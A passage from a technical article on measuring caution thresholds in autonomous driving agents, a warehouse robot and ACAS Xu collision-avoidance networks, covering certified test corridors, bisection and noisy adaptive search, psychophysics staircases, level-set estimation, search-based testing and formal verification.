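Li and colleagues found defects in 27% of all cases, including collisions, software failures and broken traffic rules. They didn't count over-caution on its own as a defect. Autoware stayed in its lane in all 381 lane-change cases, so it had no defects there. The Carla autopilot had none at traffic lights, where it stopped in every case at 10 m/s or more, although it could have gone, according to the calculation. A tester who looked only at defects would have rated Autoware the best of the four at lane changes and the Carla autopilot the best at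 traffic lights.

### Certified corridors

*Beyond Infraction Scores*, which Bulat and colleagues released in November 2026, covers seven driving agents. Six learned to drive from data. The seventh, included for comparison, is a rule-based "expert" that reads the positions of objects from the simulator. PlanT 2.0, one of the learned agents, also receives a list of objects instead of camera images. The other five are TFv6; its relative TF++; HiP-AD; BridgeDrive, which plans with a diffusion model; and SimLingo, which is built on a vision-language model.

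Bulat and colleagues organise their tests into "scenario families", each varying one measured quantity. Their software turns a written request into a series of scenes, measures the free width in each to within 5 mm, and labels the scene passable or blocked by comparing that width with a declared minimum. It also loads every object into the simulator to check that the object stays in place. The researchers rejected nine of the 23 objects intended for one family, mostly because they tipped over, rolled away or sank into the road.

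A scene counts as "certified" when its label comes from measurement. An earlier benchmark instead treated a scene as passable if the expert could get through. That rule would have mislabeled the family of scenes in which a vending machine juts into the lane. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, although every scene left at least 2.32 m free.

For each family, the researchers estimate a commitment curve and a competence curve. If a curve crosses one half within the tested range, they report either a fitted halfway point or a bracket between two tested values. If it doesn't, they report no boundary. They also calculate a summary score:

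decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable runs that the agent passes cleanly + share of blocked runs in which it stops)

An agent that always stops scores 0.5, and so does one that always goes and never touches anything on a passable scene. Distinguishing extreme caution from extreme boldness therefore requires looking at the two halves of the score separately.

### Between two parked cars

In the family with two parked cars, eight of the twelve widths are passable and the other four are below the 2.30 m floor. Each agent makes three runs at each width, for a total of 24 passable runs and 12 blocked ones.

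| Agent | Commitment threshold | Offset from 2.30 m | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 blocked runs | Mean driving score when blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | +0.84 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | +0.52 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | +0.37 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | −0.11 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | none | none | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
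| SimLingo | none | none | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

Of three separately trained versions of PlanT 2.0, one stopped in 3 of the 12 blocked runs and the other two stopped in none.

The expert, which serves as the standard for the other agents, has the largest offset and so is the most cautious. HiP-AD's offset is closest to zero, but this doesn't make its decisions the best, because its threshold is about 30 cm too low for its skill. It usually enters gaps between 2.19 and 2.51 m and usually fails to get through them cleanly.

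TFv6 refused 8 of its 24 passable runs. Its competence boundary of 2.84 m doesn't show that it was right to refuse narrower gaps, because the competence curve counts a refusal as a failure to pass cleanly. The curve therefore falls wherever the agent stops trying, whether or not it could have got through. TFv6's two boundaries are 2 cm apart, which shows that it seldom hits anything when it goes, but not what would happen if it tried a gap of 2.5 m.

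Another family gives better evidence of TFv6's skill. TFv6 attempted every width between the vending machine and the street barriers, so caution could not hide a lack of skill. It passed cleanly from 2.69 m upwards and scraped the barriers in narrower corridors. Its offset between the parked cars is only +0.13 m when measured against 2.69 m, well within the uncertainty of its threshold (2.59 to 3.06 m). The comparison is rough because skill varies from scene to scene. SimLingo managed 2.44 m between the machine and the barriers but needed 3.38 m between the parked cars.

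The right threshold also depends on how bad each of the two mistakes is. Suppose that stopping does no harm and that a collision is nine times as bad as a clean pass is good. Then an agent should go only if its chance of passing cleanly is at least 90%, which requires a wider gap than a 50% chance does. An agent that starts going at the gap where it succeeds half the time is therefore too bold. TFv6 is thus over-cautious for a car of its width, but there is little evidence that it is over-cautious for a driver of its ability. If it is not, making it bolder would help less than improving its steering.

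With only three runs per width, chance can affect the results a lot. Fixing the traffic seed doesn't help much, because CARLA can produce different results from identical commands. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same seed and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. More runs would narrow the intervals, but testing all seven agents already takes about 220 hours on one graphics processor.

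### A score that can reward pushing through

CARLA's usual driving score multiplies the share of the route an agent completes by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. An agent that stops at a blockage loses credit for most of its route, while one that pushes through has its score reduced only by the penalty. In the fully closed corridor, with the same traffic seed, TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while BridgeDrive made contact but kept driving and scored 54.5.

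This reversal doesn't always happen. SimLingo never stopped and averaged 52.2 over the blocked widths, well above the agents that always stopped. BridgeDrive didn't stop either, but its average of 36.1 was the lowest of all. The driving score therefore doesn't reliably show whether an agent is cautious or reckless in a blocked corridor.

The driving score can also mislead on passable scenes. With the vending machine in the lane, TF++ passed cleanly 8 times, refused 25 times and touched the machine 3 times. TF++ scored 50.8, while the expert scored 63.5 despite hitting the machine in every run. The refusals were over-cautious given the measured width, but the score penalized them more heavily than it penalized collisions.

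Averaged over the three driving families that contain blocked scenes or gaps too short to use, decision accuracy was 0.74 for the expert and 0.60 for TFv6, a difference within the margin of error. It was 0.28 for SimLingo and 0.26 for BridgeDrive, even though BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score.

### Refusing a plastic chair

TFv6's refusals in the scene with the vending machine and two bins suggested that clutter could trigger caution even when nothing blocked the lane. TF++, SimLingo and the expert passed cleanly in every run of that family. To test whether the type of object matters, Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, leaving about 8 m free. TFv6 refused to pass the vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each. It passed the other twelve objects every time, including a trampoline, a barbecue grill and a playground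 slide.

There were only four refusals in 42 runs, and the researchers say they need more runs to confirm the effect. But if the refusals had occurred at random, they would have involved two or fewer objects only about one time in 80. So the objects probably matter, although nobody predicted these two.

The vending machine scenes also show that intrusion depth explains little about when TFv6 refuses. In the family where the machine left a much narrower corridor, TFv6 never refused and drove into the machine in all 36 runs. The intrusions in those runs started at 0.49 m, almost the same as the half metre at which TFv6 had refused in the wider scene. Varying only the intrusion depth would not have revealed this difference.

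### Waiting for a gap in traffic

Two of the families return to the traffic engineers' problem, in which the agent has to turn left across a line of oncoming cars. The researchers vary either the cars' speed or the space between them. They measure the window for turning, which is the typical time between successive cars minus the time a car occupies the crossing area. From a standstill, the turn takes 2.02 s in one family and 1.81 s in the other, and a window is usable if it exceeds this time by at least 0.5 s. A car that is already rolling needs 1.00 s plus the same margin. If the window is too short even for that, the agent should wait.

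Every agent went in every usable window, so none showed over-caution. Each agent also faced 29 windows in which it should have waited. The expert waited in 13 of these, TFv6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned agents in none. Unlike a blocked corridor, a window that is too short by this rule may still be physically usable, because the 0.5 s margin is a convention.

TF++ stopped in all 12 blocked corridors and HiP-AD in 11, but neither waited for the oncoming cars. An agent can therefore have a sensible threshold for one hazard and none for another, so a tester can't measure its "cautiousness" in one scene and apply the result elsewhere. Only the expert came close to having a critical gap in the usual sense. When the researchers varied traffic speed, it began to go at a gap of 1.93 s and to cross cleanly at 2.08 s. TFv6 collided at easy gaps as well as hard ones, so the interval for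 its competence boundary ran from 1.54 to 6.61 s.

### A robot that stopped stopping

Bulat and colleagues also tested X-Mobility, a learned navigation policy for wheeled robots, in a simulated warehouse. Two rows of obstacles narrowed an aisle to a single gap, while the neighbouring aisle stayed open. The robot is 0.494 m wide at its widest point. This simulator is deterministic, so all the variation across the five runs at each gap width came from the policy.

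The robot's caution depended on the kind of obstacle. It tried every gap between two plain slabs but usually got through cleanly only when the gap was at least 0.90 m wide. Between pushcarts and pallets, it tried nearly every passable gap but needed about 2.25 m to get through cleanly. In front of stacked cartons, it usually waited unless the gap was at least 1.8 m, more than three times its own width. With the cartons, it stopped in all 15 blocked runs but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 passable ones. It never used the open aisle.

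The researchers then trained the policy further on demonstrations with the slabs and with the pushcarts and pallets, keeping the carton stacks for testing. In one version, they updated the whole network, which raised clean passes through passable gaps from 40 out of 115 to all 115, including those between cartons. But this version no longer stopped at any blocked gap, and all 15 of the earlier stops at the carton stacks became collisions.

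A team that measured success only on passable gaps would have seen a perfect result. Average decision accuracy also improved, from 0.34 to 0.50, because the gain in clean passes outweighed the lost stops. At the carton stacks, however, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.50. The commitment curve shows that the robot, which had been far too cautious there, no longer had a threshold.

A second version updated only the parts of the network that choose the robot's actions. It also no longer stopped at all, but its clean passes improved less, and between the slabs they fell from 23 to 21 out of 40. Becoming perfectly skilled therefore doesn't fully explain the robot's loss of caution. The study covers only one robot and one policy, and like the driving tests, it ran entirely in simulation. Nobody has yet shown that the same boundaries appear on real vehicles or robots.

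### From aggressive to ultra-conservative

Another way to measure caution is to grade the safety margin a car keeps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose two tests for independent assessors to use. The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a driving-licence exam, with set situations such as another car cutting in. The Driving Intelligence Test puts the car in simulated traffic where dangerous events are more common than in reality, then corrects for the difference to estimate a crash rate. *Part II*, which appeared in October 2026, reports the results.

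The grades come only from the competency test of Autoware.Universe in simulation. Liu and colleagues tested 14 skills in 783 cases, running each case three times, and gave the software the true positions of other road users. On a real track, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 took the competency test in two of the skills and passed all ten cases. Those results are pass or fail, so they don't show whether the Tesla was over-cautious. A Lincoln running Autoware took only the Driving Intelligence Test on the track.

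A run without a collision receives one of five grades: aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. The researchers set the boundaries using traffic rules, studies of human drivers and their own judgement. When a car follows another, for example, a time gap of 0.9 to 2.2 s is normal and more than 3 s is ultra-conservative. Autoware kept a gap of 5.5 to 9.4 s in all 120 runs. It also stopped about 7.5 m behind the other car, compared with a normal distance of 1 to 3 m.

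The grades are harder to interpret when they combine several measurements. Autoware received an ultra-conservative grade in 79% of the runs in which another car cut in front of it. But when the runs are graded only by how much of the original gap it kept, 20 of the 108 are ultra-conservative and 36 are normal. Autoware also braked at around 2 m/s² whether the situation required 0.1 or 4.9 m/s². Its apparent caution in the easy cases was therefore partly a fixed response, which was too weak in the hardest case.

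Autoware passed only 6 of the 14 skills, since a single collision was enough to fail a skill. It hit a pedestrian who crossed outside a crosswalk in 79% of runs and an oncoming car that strayed into its lane in 71%, and it never steered aside for the car. Its estimated crash rate in the simulated traffic was about 1,000 times that of human drivers. Like Apollo at the yield sign, it was over-cautious in some situations and dangerous in others, so an average grade would not describe its behavior in either.

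Most of these grades describe how a car carries out a manoeuvre, not where it switches from stopping to going. The traffic-light test comes closest to an input sweep, because it varies only how many seconds the car is from the stop line when the light turns yellow. Autoware decided correctly whether to stop or go in every case, but the standard for a correct decision is loose. At the test speed of 5 m/s, stopping counts as correct if the car is at least 0.8 s from the line, and going counts as correct up to 4.8 s. A car could switch anywhere within that 20 m range and still make a correct decision every time.

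## Searching for the threshold with fewer trials

A sweep fixes its test values in advance, so many of its trials test values where the policy's response is nearly certain. An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose each new value. For a deterministic policy that switches only once between caution and action, the simplest adaptive search is bisection, which halves the remaining range with every trial.

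### Eight trials instead of two hundred

Suppose a driving agent refuses a 2 m gap and enters a 4 m gap. Its threshold is 2.63 m, but the tester doesn't know that. The tester first tries the midpoint, 3 m. The agent enters, so the threshold must be between 2 and 3 m. The tester then tries 2.5 m and the agent refuses, so the threshold must be between 2.5 and 3 m.

| Trial | Gap width (m) | Agent | Remaining range (m) |
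|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | goes | 2.000–3.000 |
| 2 | 2.500 | stops | 2.500–3.000 |
| 3 | 2.750 | goes | 2.500–2.750 |
| 4 | 2.625 | stops | 2.625–2.750 |
| 5 | 2.688 | goes | 2.625–2.688 |
| 6 | 2.656 | goes | 2.625–2.656 |
| 7 | 2.641 | goes | 2.625–2.641 |
| 8 | 2.633 | goes | 2.625–2.633 |

Bisection needs log₂(range ÷ precision) trials, rounded up. Locating a switch to 1 cm within a 2 m range takes eight trials, because log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6. A grid with 1 cm spacing needs 199 trials between the two ends. For a precision of 1 mm, bisection needs 11 trials and the grid 1,999. No method that records only whether the agent goes can guarantee fewer trials than bisection, because in the worst case each answer rules out at most half of the remaining possibilities.

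Bisection saves trials by leaving most of the range untested, so it can miss other switches. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Apollo autopilot, merging at 15 m/s, switched three times as the distance to the approaching car grew. If it held back at every distance below 65 m, a bisection between 0 and 200 m would find the switch between 155 and 160 m. A bisection between 0 and 160 m would instead find the one between 65 and 70 m, and neither search would reveal the other switches.

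### When the answers are noisy

Bisection never returns to a half that it has ruled out, so one unlucky trial can spoil the result. The agent in the earlier five-width example had a threshold of 2.6 m and a slope of 8.9 per metre. According to its fitted curve, it enters a 2.5 m gap in 29% of runs. If it enters on the second trial, every later trial will be below 2.5 m. With eight trials between 2 and 4 m, bisection misses this agent's threshold by more than 10 cm about half the time, even though the final range is always 8 mm wide.

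An obvious remedy is to repeat each trial and go with the majority response. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, look for a method that needs fewer trials. They assume only that the probability of a positive response never falls as the value rises. A search succeeds if it finds a value where that probability is close enough to the target, for example between 40% and 60%. For the agent above, this means getting within about 5 cm of the threshold.

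The method starts by giving every possible location of the threshold an equal weight. Each trial takes place at the median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the method then multiplies the weights by 1.2 on the side where the answer places the threshold and by 0.8 on the other. If the agent goes at 3 m, the region below 3 m has 60% of the weight, and the next trial is at 2.83 m, whereas bisection would move to 2.5 m. If the agent stops at 2.83 m, the region above 3 m still has 48% of the weight, and the next trial is at 2.97 m. A wrong answer therefore adds trials, but later answers can correct it. After most of the trials, a shorter second search chooses the final estimate from the locations tested in the first.

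Gretta and Price also prove a lower bound on the average number of runs any such method needs. The worst case is a policy that acts 40% of the time below its threshold and 60% of the time above it. By their formula, finding that threshold among 200 one-centimetre intervals with 95% reliability takes at least 217 runs on average, however well the tester chooses the gap widths. A policy that nearly always goes when the gap is wide and nearly always stops when it is narrow needs far fewer runs.

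In practice, the new method improves only modestly on simple repetition. In experiments, it beat repetition when there were at least 1,000 possible locations, and with a billion, repetition needed 2.3 times as many samples. With only 200, a tester may lose little by repeating each trial. Two earlier algorithms have better theoretical guarantees than repetition, but they would outperform it only with more locations than would ever arise.

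### Staircases and QUEST

Psychologists have long used a simpler adaptive method, the staircase. In its basic form, the tester narrows the gap by a fixed step whenever the agent goes and widens it by the same step whenever the agent stops. The gap moves towards the size at which the agent is equally likely to go or stop, then varies around it. The tester estimates the threshold by averaging the gap sizes at which the direction of change reversed.

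Many staircases make the task harder only after two successes in a row, but easier after a single failure. They settle where two successes in a row have a probability of one half, so each success has a probability of √0.5, or 71%. For the example agent, that point is 10 cm above the caution threshold. A tester who borrows such a staircase from psychology would therefore overestimate the agent's caution.

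QUEST, which Watson and Pelli introduced in 1983, uses all the earlier answers instead of only the last one or two. As *Validation of the adaptive scan method* explains, it starts from a prior estimate and updates a probability distribution for the threshold after each trial. The distribution's mean is the current estimate, and its standard deviation measures the uncertainty, so the tester can stop when the standard deviation is small enough. The update requires assuming a slope for the response curve, but QUEST's successor, QUEST+, can estimate the slope and lapse rate along with the threshold.

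*Estimation of Olfactory Sensitivity Using a Bayesian Adaptive Method* compared QUEST with a one-up/two-down staircase in a smell test. QUEST's thresholds varied less between sessions, and it took slightly less time. However, it tended to reach the strongest smell sooner, which may have dulled people's sense of smell for later trials. This problem doesn't arise with a learned policy if the tester resets it before each run.

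QUEST+ has also worked well for thresholds, but less clearly for slopes. *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations* tested 72 people on judgements of size, orientation and timing. With only 64 trials, QUEST+ gave thresholds in the same range as those from constant stimuli and staircases. But its just-noticeable differences were significantly smaller than those from constant stimuli in all three tasks, so its response curves were steeper. A tester who wants to know how sharply a policy switches should therefore add some runs away from the threshold.

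Two adaptive methods may also give different thresholds. *Psychophysics with children*, a study of lapses of attention, found such differences between procedures, although an earlier study by Buss and colleagues had found comparable thresholds. A comparison of two policies' caution should therefore use the same procedure for both.

In the five-width example, 50 runs located the threshold with a standard error of 4.8 cm. A run exactly at the threshold carries more than twice the average weight of those runs, so 22 runs there would have given the same precision if the slope had already been known. Adaptive placement can therefore save at most a little over half the runs of a sweep that is already well centred. It saves much more when the tester has little idea where the policy switches.

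### More than one input

A tester could measure how a car's gap threshold changes with speed by repeating the bisection at every speed. Pokou tried a similar approach on artificial policies that divide a two-dimensional square into smooth, ordered regions. The program could observe only which action a policy takes at a chosen point. It looked for pairs of points with different actions and then bisected between them.

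With a budget of 1,000 queries, the policy that Pokou reconstructed from this search disagreed with the true one over 0.5% of the square, compared with 11.9% for random sampling. With a budget of 100,000, the figures were 0.004% and 0.8%, and the adaptive search used only about 22,000 queries. The error from random sampling hardly fell between 25,000 and 100,000 queries, which suggests that it came partly from the method of turning samples into a boundary. The adaptive search's advantage at the largest budgets may therefore be due less to where it sampled than it appears.

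The number of trials still grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each input has 200 possible values, a full grid has 40,000 points for two inputs and 8 million for three. Bisecting along every line in one direction takes about 1,600 and 320,000 trials. This is 25 times fewer in both cases, but each extra input still multiplies the number of trials by 200. Pokou argues that the difficulty depends on the complexity of the boundary and not on the number of possible situations. However, complexity in that theorem means the number of boundaries, and even a single boundary can be a large surface that takes many queries to locate.

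Level-set estimation reduces the number of trials by assuming that nearby points behave similarly. It usually relies on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate μ and an uncertainty σ for an unknown function at every point. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, adapt the method to yes-or-no responses. They model the probability of a "yes" as Φ(f(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and f is the unknown function. For a caution threshold, "yes" means acting, and the boundary is where f(x) = 0. The probability that a point lies on the cautious side is then

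π(x) = Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x))

The simplest selection rule is to test next where the model is least sure on which side a point lies:

next x = the x that maximises min(π(x), 1 − π(x))

This rule can get stuck choosing places that the tester already knows well, because at a point exactly on the estimated boundary, μ is zero and π is one half however small σ has become. *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) uses an equivalent measure of confidence and adds a small constant to keep the search exploring. The older "straddle" rule, which Bryan and colleagues proposed in 2005, instead maximises 1.96σ − |μ|. Suppose one well-tested point has μ = 0.02 and σ = 0.1, while another, hardly tested, has μ = 0.8 and σ = 1. The simplest rule chooses the first, because its 42% chance of being on the cautious side is closer to one half than the second's 21%. The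 straddle rule scores them 0.18 and 1.16, so it chooses the second.

Both rules tend to spend too many trials at the edges of the test range, where the model has neighbouring results on only one side. Letham and colleagues therefore calculate how a "yes" or a "no" at each candidate point would change the classification of the whole space, and choose the point with the greatest expected benefit. In their simulations, this look-ahead was critical for good results with many inputs. When they considered only the effect on the candidate point itself, the search still favoured the edges.

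The smoothness assumption is a problem for policies that switch abruptly, such as a deterministic policy whose action jumps from stopping to going. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) notes that level-set methods use Gaussian processes when the measured quantity is at least continuous, and compares level-set methods with classification-based methods for models that jump. The tester can sometimes avoid the jump by recording a continuous quantity that the decision depends on, such as the probability a network assigns to going.

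A tester also has to decide when to stop. Level-set methods commonly sort points into above the level, below it, and undetermined. *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (2025) adds a rule for ending the search once it reaches a chosen accuracy.

Combining several inputs into one can also reduce the number of trials. For tests in which another car cuts in, Liu and colleagues sorted the possible situations into five risk levels, from trivial to infeasible, by how hard the tested car would have to brake. One could then bisect on required braking alone. But if the policy responds to distance or speed in some other way, situations that require equal braking will produce different actions, and the response curve will look more gradual than it is.

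### Searches for failure

Software testers have also developed adaptive searches for learned policies, but mostly to find failures. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents that play Super Mario Bros. A search program first plays the level without the agent. Whenever Mario dies, the program backtracks and tries another action, until it finds a route to the goal. It then marks the places on this route where it had tried a next step and had to backtrack. These are "boundary states", which are still safe but from which a wrong action can make death unavoidable.

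Because an action can have random effects, the program repeats it. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the program needs log(1 − c)/log(1 − p) repetitions to see it at least once with confidence c, which is 22 for p = 0.1 and c = 90%. Trained agents then started from the boundary states and played for 40 steps. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed 10% of these tests, while one with the largest set of actions failed 38%.

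In *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) looked for pairs of nearly identical starting states where a driving network stays in its lane for 12.5 s from one state but not from the other. The states in one pair differed only in starting speed, which was about 24 km/h in one and 27 km/h in the other. Their program, GenBO, starts from two easy states and repeatedly makes them harder by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, turning it or speeding it up. It then bisects the resulting list of states to find a pair. GenBO found an average of 6.1 pairs per search, compared with 1.8 for an evolutionary algorithm.

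The bisection relies on the changes making driving steadily harder. The researchers tested this statistically and found that the car generally strayed further from the centre as the changes accumulated. A general trend can still contain reversals, in which case GenBO returns one pair and may miss others. The simulator's randomness also means that a pair's outcomes can change between runs. GenBO therefore ran each pair three more times and kept it if the two outcomes differed at least twice. In ten further runs, however, a pair counted if the difference recurred at least once.

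Both methods look for failure boundaries. A boundary state in Super Mario depends on the game, not the agent, so it is closer to a reference threshold, marking where the right action still matters. GenBO's pairs depend on the driving network, but they show where it starts to fail rather than where it stops attempting the task.

To find a switch from waiting to acting, a tester would have to change several parts of GenBO:

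- The program would record whether the policy attempts the task, whatever the outcome. It would also need a time limit, since a car that waits for 10 s may still go later.
- The search would start from one state where the policy waits and another where it acts, instead of two where it succeeds.
- The changes would have to make acting steadily more warranted, and the tester would check the trend in the policy's actions instead of its distance from the lane's centre.
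- The search would have to include easy situations, because over-caution often appears where nothing is dangerous.

Search-based testing in 2026 is still mostly used to find failures. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learning policies, describes these searches as a way to find inputs on which an agent fails its task. Needless waiting can count as a failure under that definition, but it then gets the same label as a crash.

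*AdaT²* (2026), a method for testing conversational agents, is closer to what is needed to study caution. It takes a condition from the rules an agent must follow and tests requests on either side of it. In one example, a bank's agent may raise a debit card's daily withdrawal limit only if it hasn't done so in the last 24 hours. The agent is too cautious if it refuses a permitted increase and too bold if it grants a forbidden one.

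Such a test shows the direction of an error, but not how far the agent's switching point is from the rule. A tester could measure that distance by varying the time since the last increase. If the agent refuses immediately after an increase and agrees 48 hours later, bisection locates the switching point to the minute in 12 trials, provided that the agent answers consistently. An agent that switches after 30 hours has an offset of +6 hours.

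### When one switch is a safe assumption

For some decision problems, mathematicians have proved that the best policy switches from one action to another at a single threshold. *Online Reinforcement Learning of Optimal Threshold Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Roy, Borkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a queue with several classes of customer. Accepting a customer earns a reward, but a longer queue costs more. The best policy accepts customers of a given class until the queue reaches a certain length and then turns them away. Classes that pay less have the same limit or a lower one.

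The proofs typically show that the advantage of one action over the other changes in only one direction. If each extra customer in the queue makes accepting the next one less attractive, the advantage of accepting can fall from positive to negative only once. Pokou lists inventory control and resource allocation among other problems with such results, and notes that a single threshold need not exist when these conditions fail.

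A learned policy doesn't have to share the structure of the best one. Roy and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning searches among all policies. With 11 possible queue lengths and one class of customer, there are 2,048 policies for when to accept. Only 12 of them accept up to some length and reject beyond it, including those that always or never accept. Training usually favours good policies, but it may leave mistakes at queue lengths that rarely occur.

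Roy and colleagues avoid this by letting their algorithm learn only the switching points. A sudden switch gives the algorithm no gradient to follow, so during training they replace it with a logistic curve, much like the response curves that testers fit. The resulting policy has one switch for each class by design, and the algorithm learned faster than standard methods in their simulations. This works only if the designers already know which input should determine the switch. The camera images that a driving network receives have no built-in order along which to place one.

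Pokou shows that a search can become much less accurate when it wrongly assumes an orderly boundary. With about 22,000 queries, the adaptive method got 0.004% of the square wrong for smooth policies and 18.6% wrong for irregular ones. Real driving agents can also break this assumption, as Apollo and TFv6 did.

After a bisection, a tester can check for extra switches by adding runs across the whole range. For a deterministic policy, nine runs at 20 cm intervals between 2 and 4 m would reveal any stretch at least 20 cm wide where the agent does the opposite of what it would do if there were only one switch. Narrower stretches could still lie between the test points, and ruling those out requires formal verification.

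## Finding the threshold by formal verification

A formal verifier uses a network's weights instead of test runs. The user specifies a region of inputs and a kind of output, and the verifier searches the region for an input that produces such an output. To check for over-caution, the user would specify a region where acting is warranted and "wait" as the output.

The answer may be a counterexample, which is one specific input at which the policy waits needlessly. It may also be a proof that no such input exists. In that case the policy acts everywhere in the region, including at all the values between the test points of a sweep. If the verifier runs out of time, the question stays open. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write the query as

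violation ⇔ there is an x in X such that f(x) is in Y

where f is the network, X is the region and Y is the set of outputs that count as violations.

A series of such queries can locate a threshold. Suppose a network has learned the earlier rule of entering a gap if it is wider than 2.2 m plus 2 cm for every km/h of speed. The tester asks whether the network ever waits at a gap of at least t metres, at any speed from 10 to 40 km/h, and bisects on t. The verifier finds a case of waiting when t is below 3.0 m and proves that there is none when t is above it. Asking instead whether the network ever goes at a gap of up to t metres gives a limit of 2.4 m. Between 2.4 and 3.0 m the decision depends on the speed, which a sweep at one speed would not reveal.

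Bisecting on regions is safe even if the policy switches several times, because a policy that never waits at gaps of 2.9 m or more also never waits at gaps of 3 m or more. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that the same kind of search can measure how far an input has to move before the network's decision changes. At one of their test points, shifts of up to 0.025 in each input never changed the decision, but shifts of up to 0.05 could.

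### Bounding the difference between two scores

A policy network usually calculates a score for each action and takes the action with the highest score. With two actions, only the difference matters, so let f be the score for acting minus the score for waiting. The verifier calculates a lower and an upper bound on f that hold across the whole region. If both are positive, the policy acts everywhere, and if both are negative, it waits everywhere. If the bounds have opposite signs, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, a method called branch and bound.

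A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. A ReLU is a unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 3) − 0.5

The policy acts if f is positive. When x is below 1, both ReLUs are zero and f is −0.5. Between 1 and 3, f equals x − 1.5, and above 3 it equals 4.5 − x. The policy therefore acts only when x is between 1.5 and 4.5.

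Bisection starts from one value where the policy waits, such as 0, and one where it acts, such as 4. It tries 2, then 1, then 1.5, and closes in on the switch at 1.5, but it doesn't detect that the policy starts waiting again at 4.5. Extending the range to 6 doesn't help, because bisection needs endpoints with different actions and the policy waits at both 0 and 6. A tester who checked only those endpoints might conclude that the policy never acts.

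The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which calculates the lowest and highest value of each ReLU separately and then combines them.

| Region of x | ReLU(x − 1) | ReLU(x − 3) | Bounds on f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | wait |
| 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | split |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | act |
| 3 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −2.5 to 3.5 | split |
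| 5 to 6 | 4 to 5 | 2 to 3 | −2.5 to 0.5 | split |

Between 3 and 5, f ranges only from −0.5 to 1.5. The verifier's bounds are wider because the lower one combines the value of ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 with the value of ReLU(x − 3) at x = 5, and x can't be 3 and 5 at once. This error shrinks as the pieces get smaller. Once they are 0.125 wide, the only undecided ones lie between 1.5 and 1.625 and between 4.25 and 4.625. The verifier has then found both switches and proved that the policy doesn't switch anywhere else between 0 and 6.

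Modern verifiers avoid much of the splitting by using straight lines as bounds. Suppose the input h of a ReLU can vary between a negative number l and a positive number u. Then

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1, and the verifier can choose the α that gives the tightest result. Take the region from 2 to 4, where interval arithmetic puts f between −1.5 and 2.5 and so decides nothing. There, x − 3 varies from −1 to 1, so ReLU(x − 3) is at most (x − 2)/2. Substituting this gives f ≥ (x − 1) − (x − 2) − 0.5 = 0.5, which proves in one step that the policy acts throughout the region.

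A verifier can also split on the ReLUs instead of the input. Once it assumes whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network is linear, and algebra gives the exact points where the policy switches. In the example, only three combinations of signs can occur. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

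### Needless alerts in the air

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good test case because its designers try to minimise unnecessary alerts as well as collisions. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, can advise a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or declare the aircraft "clear of conflict". A turn is the cautious response, since it interrupts the flight, and "clear of conflict" lets the aircraft carry on with its task.

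Engineers first built ACAS Xu as a lookup table of more than 2 GB, then trained 45 networks, totaling less than 3 MB, to replace it. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used.

Katz and colleagues used their verifier, also called Reluplex, to check ten properties of these networks. Four of them concern needless or excessive turns.

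| Property | What the network should do | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is at least 12,000 ft away, more than 40° off the nose and flying in nearly the opposite direction | Proved | 50 hours |
| 10 | Do the same from 36,000 ft, at high speeds, after a strong left turn | Proved | 5.5 hours |
| 7 | Never advise a strong turn when vertical separation will last another 100 s | No answer | Timed out |
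| 8 | With the same 100 s and the other aircraft behind, follow a weak left turn only with another or with "clear of conflict" | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the lookup table that had already appeared in simulations, and the researchers planned to remove the discrepancy by retraining the network. Property 7 was harder to check because its region includes almost every possible encounter. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing*, a 2021 paper on targeted random testing, later reported an input that violates property 7, showing that the network sometimes advises a strong turn with 100 s to spare. Finding one bad input is often much easier than proving that none exist, so it makes sense to run a quick search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

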